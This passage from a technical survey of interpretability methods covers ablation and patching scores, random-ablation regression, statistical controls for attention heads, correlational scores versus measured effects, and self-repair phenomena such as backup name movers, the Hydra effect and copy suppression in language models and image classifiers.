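Guo and colleagues compute S for two interventions on the same component at the last position of the prompt. The first swaps in the component's output from a donor prompt, and the second sets the output to zero. They pick the donor from the ten prompts most similar in logit difference and in how much each layer contributes directly to the logits. They subtract the score for zeroing from the score for swapping. A positive result means that swapping disrupts the answer more than zeroing does, which suggests that the component carries information specific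 to the prompt. A negative result means that the later layers depend on some output from the component but are less sensitive to which prompt it came from.

They applied this to the 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using 500 pairs of prompts that ask for a fact. The first MLP had the highest score. Three standard methods had ranked it lower among the 24 components: zero ablation put it 9th, direct share of the logits 11th and AtP* 13th. Swapping disrupted the answer 2.31 times as much as zeroing, with scores of roughly 0.18 and 0.08. Both scores use squares, so this gap comes from the replacement value, not the squaring.

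For example, GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output on this prompt with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" dropped from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions.

One experiment tested what the first MLP carries by using donors that had either the same subject as the recipient or the same relation, such as being a citizen of a country. The score for swapping was 0.214 when donor and recipient shared neither, 0.172 when they shared the subject, and 0.081 when they shared the relation, so the MLP seems to carry mostly information about the relation. Attention layer 9 showed the opposite pattern, with its score falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared the subject.

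A simpler explanation for part of the MLP result may be that the swap acts like a change of the last word. Prompts about different relations often end in different words, such as "by" and "in", and the first MLP's input is the last word plus whatever a single attention layer has added to it.

The ranking also depends on the task and the model. On IOI prompts, the largest positive differences were in attention layers 9 and 10, where the name movers are, and the difference for the first MLP was negative. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top component for factual recall was the first attention layer instead of the first MLP.

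To test their ranking, Guo and colleagues kept only its top two components for factual recall (the first MLP and attention layer 9) and set the other 22 to zero. GPT-2 small retained 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.4% when they chose the components by zero ablation. The result is notable because their ranking was based mainly on swaps, while the test itself was a form of zero ablation.

### Ablating many components at random

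So far, the rest of the model has been in one fixed state, either clean or corrupted. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, vary it at random. For a single input, they ablate a random few per cent of the components, record the output, and repeat this many thousands of times with new random subsets. They then fit a linear regression:

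Y ≈ b + w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + w_N k_N

Here kᵢ is 1 if component i was kept and 0 if it was ablated. The coefficient wᵢ estimates how much keeping component i adds to the output, averaged over random ablations of the other components.

This is a different quantity from the effect of a single ablation. Take the formula with a product term again, with M and B as two components:

Y = βM + γB + θMB

where each is 1 if kept and 0 if ablated. Ablating M alone lowers the output by β + θ, because B is always present. If the researcher ablates each component independently with probability α, B is present only in a fraction 1 − α of the runs, so the coefficient of M is β + θ(1 − α). The table shows the results for AND and OR gates.

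| Gate | Single ablation | Regression, 10% ablated | Regression, 50% ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The regression detects that each input of the OR gate matters, which a single ablation misses. But the coefficient depends on the fraction of components ablated, so that fraction is part of the definition of the effect. At 50%, the regression can no longer distinguish the two gates.

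Shah and colleagues tested the method by predicting the output after new random ablations. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters, each ablation removed 5% of the filters. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single ablations. For GPT-2 on short stories, with 2.5% of 64,512 components ablated, the correlation was 0.85. For the larger language model Phi-2, on yes-or-no questions about a text, it was 0.66.

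These correlations are surprisingly high for a model without interaction terms, although a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance unexplained. The comparison with single ablations favours the regression, because the test ablates many components at once and the regression was fitted to data of that kind. A single ablation gives the exact effect of ablating one component alone.

The regression on ResNet-50 used 100,000 ablated runs per image, while measuring every filter separately takes 22,720. But Shah and colleagues report that their regression still did better with a fifth of its runs, so its advantage doesn't depend on using more runs.

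Because the regression gives a separate set of coefficients for each input, it can also show how a component's effect differs between subgroups. Shah and colleagues compare the mean coefficient in two groups using a t-statistic:

t = (mean in group 1 − mean in group 2) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s² is the variance of the coefficients within a group and n is the number of inputs. They tried this on a classifier that had learned to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. It was 96% accurate overall but only 47% accurate on its worst subgroup, because it had learned to associate hair colour with gender and did poorly on blond men. Using 20 training images from each subgroup, they identified 26 filters to set to zero. Accuracy on the worst subgroup rose to 85%, at a cost of 5% in overall accuracy. An overall ATE would have been little help in finding these filters, since a filter that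 hurts a small group can help on average.

### Comparing an effect with other heads

With enough prompts, almost any component will have an ATE that differs significantly from zero, since almost every component changes the output at least slightly. A more useful test is whether the effect is larger than expected from an arbitrary component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, worked through such a test on GPT-2 small and found several mistakes that can be made in running it.

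The first was a programming error. An attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end in one vector, then multiplies this vector by a matrix that mixes them. To ablate one head, a researcher has to zero its part of the vector before the multiplication. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the same size after the multiplication, which removes a bit of every head's contribution. The effects from this code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The faulty code still produced a plausible ranking, so its output would not have revealed the mistake. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also patches heads before the multiplication.

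The second problem was that accuracy can miss damage to the model. Huang's main task was to continue a repeated sequence of four random words, so after "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3" the model should predict w4. GPT-2 small did this correctly 99.5% of the time. It never got the control task right, which was to add two numbers between 1 and 20, so its accuracy there was already 0% and couldn't fall. On the copying task, accuracy falls only if another word becomes more likely than the right one. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the right answer's probability, which can change in both tasks.

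Huang measured the effect of ablating each of the 144 heads on 100 copying prompts, selected the five heads with the largest effects, and remeasured the effects of those five on 100 new prompts. The second measurement matters because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. If none of the 144 heads had any effect and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05, the largest estimate would be about 0.13 on average.

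| Heads | Mean effect on new copying prompts (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Five random heads | 0.029 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

A nat is one unit of the natural logarithm, so an effect of 0.412 means that ablating one of the selected heads typically divides the probability of the right word by about 1.5. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of each kind, and none matched the selected heads, which gives a p-value of 1/1001, or about 0.001. The ranking of all 144 heads was stable between the two sets of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

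These heads clearly matter for copying, but they may also matter for everything else. To check, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the addition task from its effect on the copying task. The difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, the difference was 0.492 and the p-value 0.001. So the evidence that the selected heads are specific to copying is good in DistilGPT2 but weak in GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small can't do the addition task, and a control task it can do would have made the comparison more informative.

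The heads Huang selected also give some reason for caution. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the whole model. None is an induction head from the IOI circuit, although induction heads are best known for copying repeated sequences. Zeroing one induction head may have little effect if the others can do the same job.

Another kind of control changes the donor instead of the head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* patches the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different random tokens. If this patch restores the behaviour equally well, the heads must be carrying something that does not depend on the particular tokens. The paper attributes an effect to the circuit only if patching from the matched donor works better than both this patch and patching an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit.

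### Comparing a trained network with a random one

A method can also produce a convincing result from a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any effect, about seven would still be significant at the 5% level.

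The paper reproduces the problem in a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some of the network's activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove correlations this weak but wouldn't help with the probe, because even random layers pass on some of the information in the words they receive.

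The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. When the researchers applied this test to probes for sentiment, the probes did far better than chance on every layer of the trained BERT, but not significantly better than on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is present in the words and the test measures only what training has added.

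The answer also depends on what the researchers randomise. For probes that predict a place's location from its name, they kept the trained word embeddings of the small model Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the last layers. Randomising the embeddings too would instead have tested whether the model as a whole had learned anything about geography.

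All three tests are about probes, which measure correlation. The paper cites other work in which causal methods also produced explanations for random networks. Ablating a head in a random network changes that network's output, so the measured effect is real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the head performs a meaningful task. Vig and colleagues had included a check of this kind in their study of gender bias, which almost disappeared in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights.

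## Comparisons of correlational scores with measured effects

Several groups have computed a correlational score from recorded activity and measured an effect by intervening, both for the same components. To see whether the two agree, they usually compute a rank correlation across components, which is about 0 if the score does not help identify influential components. This rank correlation differs from the correlation between one component's activity and the behaviour across prompts, so a value of 0 does not show that any particular component affects the behaviour without correlating with it.

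Noisy measurements also lower the figure. For an ordinary correlation,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of effects)

where reliability is the share of the variation between components that is not measurement error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and the scores have a reliability of 0.9. If most ablations barely change the output, the measured effects might have a reliability of only 0.2, and the observed correlation would then be about 0.25.

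### Selective neurons in image classifiers

In the late 2010s, the debate was about neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class of image, such as dogs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend on such neurons more than on others. They used networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). In the convolutional networks, they treated the whole output of one filter as a unit. They scored each unit by

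selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its mean activity on the class it responds to most, and μ_rest its mean activity on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the error on test images rose. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for the MNIST network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, so the more selective filters in the CIFAR-10 network tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar for ImageNet and when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which credits a unit for carrying a little information about many classes. As *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*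 (2018) summarizes the finding, the units that a network relied on were as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones.

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero because setting them to their means did more damage. In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, setting the massive activations to zero did more damage than setting them to their means. Zero was probably less damaging to the units Morcos and colleagues studied because those units use ReLU, which turns every negative input into zero, so they often output zero on ordinary images.

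A unit that detects one class may matter only for that class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the damage to each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet they trained to recognize 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it is hard to see in an average over all classes.

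For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. When Zhou and colleagues ranked units by the damage to their worst-hit class, selectivity became a good predictor, although it still predicted overall damage poorly. The largest of 365 per-class differences will always be partly noise, but noise wouldn't explain why the damaged classes matched what the units detected. For example, removing a waterfall detector lowered the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. When they removed the ten units that mattered most for a class together, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

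Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, raised two further objections, that neurons compensate for one another and that scores from different layers are not comparable. They trained small fully connected networks, 50 per setting on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, and 35 per setting on CIFAR-10. To account for compensation between neurons, they removed neurons cumulatively from one end of a ranking and recorded how quickly accuracy fell.

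When they ranked all the neurons of a network together, they confirmed the earlier result. In the MNIST networks, removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more damage than removing neurons at random. But when they ranked the neurons within each layer, the more selective and informative neurons were also the more important ones, at least in networks that used ReLU. Four invented neurons show how both can be true:

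| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Damage when ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Early | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | Early | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | Late | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | Late | 0.7 | 2 |

Within each layer, ablating a more selective neuron does more damage. Across all four layers, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.6, because late neurons are more selective and matter less individually. This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups that differ in other ways reverses a relationship. The paradox cannot fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, who also looked at each layer separately and found no positive relationship. The remaining difference may come from removing neurons one at a time, or from the type of network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) interprets the cumulative results as a sign that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

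### Training networks without selective neurons

Ablation can only show what happens when a network loses a neuron it was trained with. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, wanted to know whether networks need selective neurons in the first place. They added a term to the training objective:

loss = usual prediction error − α · mean selectivity

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

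Leavitt and Morcos found that discouraging selectivity in ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. They also checked whether the networks trained to be less selective had merely spread the same selectivity over combinations of neurons, and found that the penalty on selectivity had suppressed it more generally.

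These results show that a network can classify images well with very little selectivity. However, a network trained under the penalty can learn to solve the task differently, so selective neurons may still contribute to classification in an ordinary network. AlexNet may well depend on its bed detector even if a differently trained AlexNet would not need one.

The early results for language were also mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues, in which ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. Amjad and colleagues explain that Dalvi's group had ranked the neurons by the weights of a trained classifier, so here a probe did identify neurons that mattered. But researchers who ablated a well-known "sentiment neuron" in another language model found no clear effect on its performance.

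### Attention weights and the importance of words

An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of vectors, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, with one vector for each word. Many researchers had treated the weights as a measure of how much each word mattered to the model's decision. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other measures of importance: how much the output changed when they removed each word in turn, and how sensitive the output was to each word when they held the weights fixed. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), Jain and Wallace found no consistent correlation between the weights and either measure.

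Removing a word measures the effect of the word rather than the effect of its attention weight, because the word can also affect the output by changing the vectors of its neighbours. Jain and Wallace therefore also changed the weights themselves. They shuffled the weights, and they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave a similar output, and found many.

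This result shows that the model does not need exactly these attention weights, but it doesn't show that the weights have no effect. If v₁ and v₂ are nearly the same, a researcher can move all the weight from one word to the other almost without changing the sum, even though setting both weights to zero might change the answer completely. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a related objection in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), arguing that a trained model computes its attention weights together with the rest of its parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace chose alternative weights separately for each input. They also argued that the conclusion depends on what one expects of an explanation.

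Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and measured the effects on the classifiers' outputs. Higher weights tended to have larger effects in some respects, but rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better than the size of the weights did. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. A researcher could reasonably use it to decide which words to test first.

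### Directions that detect and directions that steer

A probe for truthfulness defines a direction in activation space, and researchers often reuse this direction for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) examines whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best one for changing the model's behaviour. An example with two coordinates shows why it might not be.

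Suppose activations on true statements average 2 higher than those on false statements in the first coordinate and 1 higher in the second. Within each class, the variance is 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The mean difference is the direction (2, 1). The best linear probe divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.5, 4). It relies mostly on the second coordinate, where the means are closer but the classes overlap less. If the activations follow normal distributions, the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the mean difference.

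Suppose the model's answer depends only on how far the activation moves along the mean difference. A push along the probe direction moves it 55% as far along the mean difference as an equally long push in that direction. The probe detects truthfulness better because it avoids the noisy coordinate, but steering requires moving that coordinate too.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, which are correlated with each other. Sadeghi and Becker computed a whole family of directions:

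w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of the activations within a class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for the variation within each class, as the probe did in the example. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of Δμ.

They tested 13 values of λ, and Δμ itself, in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They measured truthfulness on a set of questions with true and false answers, and sentiment on restaurant and business reviews. A strong push can change behaviour just by disrupting the model, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

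In all six combinations of model and concept, detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance within a class. The best probes ranked a random pair of texts correctly 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for Δμ. Directions nearer to Δμ, with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, steered most strongly. A simple prediction that counts only movement along Δμ, as in the example, correctly located the best steering directions in all six cases.

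The size of the disagreement depended on the concept. The table gives the best probe's steering effect as a share of the effect of Δμ, over the three models.

| Concept | Effect of the best probe relative to Δμ |
| --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | 21–64% |
| Sentiment | 99–111% |

The best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference. An intermediate direction did better by 27–56%, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. They also tested a third concept, whether a question is one the model cannot answer, and counted how often steering turned an uncertain wrong answer into "I don't know". The probe and the mean difference had almost the same effect in Qwen (28 and 30 percentage points) and Gemma (18 for both), but the probe had a smaller effect in LLaMA (32 against 44).

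When the truthfulness and sentiment tests were repeated at ten depths in each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to Δμ as the best probes in 59 of 60 cases. This count includes any ties, so the two directions may not have differed clearly in every case. The study is more informative than a comparison of one probe with one steering vector because it shows how detection and steering change along the path between the two. However, its probes come from a formula, and probes trained in the usual way might behave somewhat differently.

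### Layers of speech recognizers

Speech recognizers make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. One idea for reducing the gap is to find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes the groups, then push the disadvantaged group's activations towards the other group's. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried this in three recognizers, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. They trained probes on every layer to predict a speaker's sex, age or accent, then steered at different layers and measured the word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words per hundred words spoken.

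If probe accuracy predicted where to intervene, steering would help most at the layers with the most accurate probes. The table shows the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and how much steering helps. The steering directions came either from the difference between the groups' means or from the probe.

| Model | Attribute | Direction | Rank correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
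| Whisper | Sex | Mean difference | 0.004 | 0.99 |
| Whisper | Sex | Probe | −0.29 | 0.16 |
| HuBERT | Age | Mean difference | 0.64 | 0.001 |
| HuBERT | Age (second set of recordings) | Probe | 0.51 | 0.01 |

For HuBERT, the probe and steering results agree. In the third row, the best layer for the probe was 13 and the best for steering was 12, so a researcher who started from the probe would have looked in nearly the right place. The rank correlation of 0.004 for Whisper is weak evidence that probe and steering results are unrelated. These models have only about 25 layers to compare, so that value is compatible with true correlations from about −0.4 to 0.4, and even this range is too narrow because neighbouring layers are not independent.

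Whisper also had little room for improvement. Its error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 points, so the ranking of layers by steering benefit may be mostly noise. By comparison, HuBERT's gap between teenagers and people in their forties was 9.9 points.

The effects were small everywhere. Bourrel and colleagues examined 22 settings more closely. The error rate fell in 18 of them, and in nine the confidence interval excluded zero, but the largest reduction was less than 0.7 points. Most of these settings were chosen because they had looked promising, so even these figures are probably too favourable.

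In one Wav2Vec2 experiment, researchers steered recordings of men along the probe's direction from male to female. At the next layer, the share that a probe classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the error rate also rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. By the final layer, the probe's classifications were almost the same with and without steering (40.56% and 39.67% female), so the later layers had largely undone the shift. The largest reduction in errors, measured on just 36 recordings, came from steering HuBERT on Spanish speakers, even though only 47% of the recordings moved to the English side of the probe.

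The probe and the error rate also measure different things. A voice can reveal a speaker's sex without making the words harder to recognize, so an accurate probe for sex gives little reason to expect steering to reduce errors.

### Shared features in chain-of-thought reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, investigated whether a model that answers directly relies on the same internal features as when it reasons first. They compared five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions about logic, science and arithmetic. With a sparse autoencoder, they listed the features that were active just before the answer in each run. They then computed three measures of overlap between the two lists, and one measured effect:

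Δp = probability of the answer − its probability after removing the shared features

Here the rank correlation is across questions instead of components. It measures whether removing the shared features does more damage on questions with high overlap. Averaged over layers, it lay between −0.02 and 0.22 for every combination of model, question set and overlap measure. A question with above-median overlap had a 54% probability of also having an above-median Δp, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

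Some of these correlations could hardly have been high because the effects or the overlap scores varied too little. For the two Qwen models, the median Δp on the easier science questions was 1.00, so removing the features destroyed the answer almost completely on at least half of the questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, the median was 0.01. Llama's main overlap score on the logic questions had a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of only 0.03. But restricted range does not fully explain the low correlations. Gemma-2-9B had a median Δp of 0.32 on the logic questions, far from both extremes, and the correlation between Δp and the main overlap score was still only 0.09.

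In the same experiments, the amount of overlap predicted the effect poorly, but the shared features themselves were important. On the easier science questions, removing them from Gemma-2-9B lowered the probability of the answer by 0.82 on average, while removing random features that were not shared lowered it by at most 0.07. This comparison is a little unfair, because Gemma had about 53 shared features per question and only about 33 others active in the direct answer, so the random sets usually could not remove as many features.

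Another test in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* avoids the problem by keeping features instead of removing them. When the researchers replaced the activation with the contribution of the shared features alone, Gemma recovered 95% of the answer's probability. The same number of features, drawn at random from those active in the direct answer, recovered only 14%. Here a correlational criterion, being active in both runs, did pick out features that mattered. This may be partly because shared features tend to be strongly active, since removing the same number of the most active features had the same effect of 0.82.

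Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, scored features separately for activating on a concept in the input and for producing it in the output, and found that features rarely scored highly on both. Steering worked two to three times better after they discarded the features with little effect on the output. Most researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it and expect steering with it to produce the same concept.

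### Strong and weak correlations, large and small effects

The table sorts examples from these studies by the strength of the correlational evidence and the size of the measured effect. "Large" and "small" are relative to the other components or directions in the same study.

| | Large effect | Small effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong correlation | AlexNet's bed detector, for accuracy on bedrooms (Zhou and colleagues); the best sentiment probes (Sadeghi and Becker); features shared between direct and reasoned answers (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*) | The bed detector, for overall accuracy (Zhou and colleagues); many highly selective units (Morcos and colleagues); the best truthfulness probes (Sadeghi and Becker); the probe direction for sex in Wav2Vec2 (Bourrel and colleagues) |
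| Weak correlation | Less selective filters in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network (Morcos and colleagues); the mean difference for truthfulness, a worse detector than the best probe (Sadeghi and Becker) | Random features active only in the direct answer (*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*) |

The bed detector appears in both columns because its effect depends on which outcome is measured. Its selectivity and the damage both concern particular kinds of rooms. In several of the disagreements, the score and the effect concern different things, such as a speaker's sex and transcription errors. But they can disagree even when they concern the same thing, since the truthfulness probes detected the property that the researchers were trying to change.

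The entries in the bottom left cell are weak correlations only loosely speaking. A filter with low selectivity may still carry some information about every class, and the mean difference for truthfulness detected true answers better than chance. None of the studies in the table documents an individual component whose activity has a near-zero correlation with a behaviour and whose effect a second study has confirmed. The studies compared whole populations of neurons, layers, directions or questions, so they were not designed to find such a component.

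The closest case is the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Two groups found that these activations are essential to the model, although their variation contributes almost nothing. The correlation between the activations and the model's performance is therefore probably close to zero, but this is inferred rather than measured.

A direct search would take little compute in a small model. Researchers who patch all 144 heads of GPT-2 small already run the model on every clean prompt, so they could record each head's activity and the logit difference during those runs. They could then pick the heads whose correlations are near zero on half of the prompts, check their correlations and effects on the other half, and repeat the test on a new set of prompts.

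## Backup and opposing components that hide an effect

Finding components that affect a behaviour without correlating with it depends on ablation. But after an ablation, later components recompute their outputs, and their changes can make up for much of the loss, making the ablated component look less important than it was.

### Causes that a counterfactual test misses

Ablation studies can miss causes when either of two events would have produced the effect alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one throw at a time identifies neither as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The OR gate is a simple case, since each of its inputs had an NIE of zero.

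In a related case called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's rock is the cause, even though Billy's would have broken the bottle without it. Mueller counts backup heads as a case of preemption and argues that ablating single components would reveal the primary component but not its backup. But single ablations also miss the primary component when the backup fully replaces it, because then neither ablation changes the output.

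Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of similar components usually add up, so each component makes some measurable difference. But researchers often keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold, so a cause with a small remaining effect can still be left out of the circuit. Mueller recommends ablating components in combination and activating them in runs where they are normally inactive, as denoising does. In GPT-2 small, denoising ranked several backup name movers much higher than noising did.

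### How the backup name movers came to light

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) together. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts that used the same sentence template but three unrelated names. The average still indicated that a name belongs in this place, but not which name. Other heads then began to copy "Mary" to the output.

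Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The drop of 0.28 correctly measures how much worse the model does without the name movers, but it understates their role in how the intact model produces its answer. The backup heads were already active as a group before the ablation, when they contributed 0.57.

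### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* reports the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalling facts. Using replacement values from other prompts, the researchers compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. They had expected it to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer also removes input to later layers.

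"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives an example in which attention layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was ablated. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less after the ablation.

A toy model in the paper separates the two mechanisms. The component's output x normally equals some input u, and the final output is y = x + f(x, u).

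| Mechanism | f(x, u) | y in the normal run | y when x is set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 if x = u, otherwise u | u | u |

Ablating a component x leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, a later component always cancels x, so x never affects the output. Under self-repair, x produces the output in the normal run and something else produces it after the ablation, so only self-repair is a case of preemption.

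Across 1,209 prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. The compensation there was close to proportional to the direct effect of the ablated layer, which explained 92% of the variance in compensation at layer 23 of 32. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLPs that erased less. Attention layers taking over played a larger part at earlier layers.

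Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

### Rescaling and erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text and ablated single heads instead of whole layers. They defined it as

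self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda measured this in several model families, using a million tokens of text for Pythia-1B. Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the logit rose after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

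They did identify two contributors. The first is LayerNorm, the step that rescales the final residual stream by dividing it by a factor S proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

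Suppose the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02, and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The logit changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss, although no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Rescaling should matter less for a logit difference, which is usually smaller than the logit itself. The same 2% adds only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56. This fits what Gong and colleagues found when they fixed the rescaling factor at its clean value: the backup name movers kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

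The other contributor is a small set of MLP neurons that partly erase what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and the neurons subtract 0.6 in response, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.4 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this loss of erasure "anti-erasure" and found that different neurons are responsible for it on different prompts.

### Copy suppression

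Attention head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, works in a similar way. McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied it and named its behaviour copy suppression. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a copy-suppression head as one that attends to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

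On an IOI prompt, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", which causes head 10.7 to attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. If a researcher ablates the name movers, head 10.7 no longer attends mainly to "Mary". According to Gupta and colleagues, copy-suppression heads attend about equally to both names when the name movers' signal is missing from their input.

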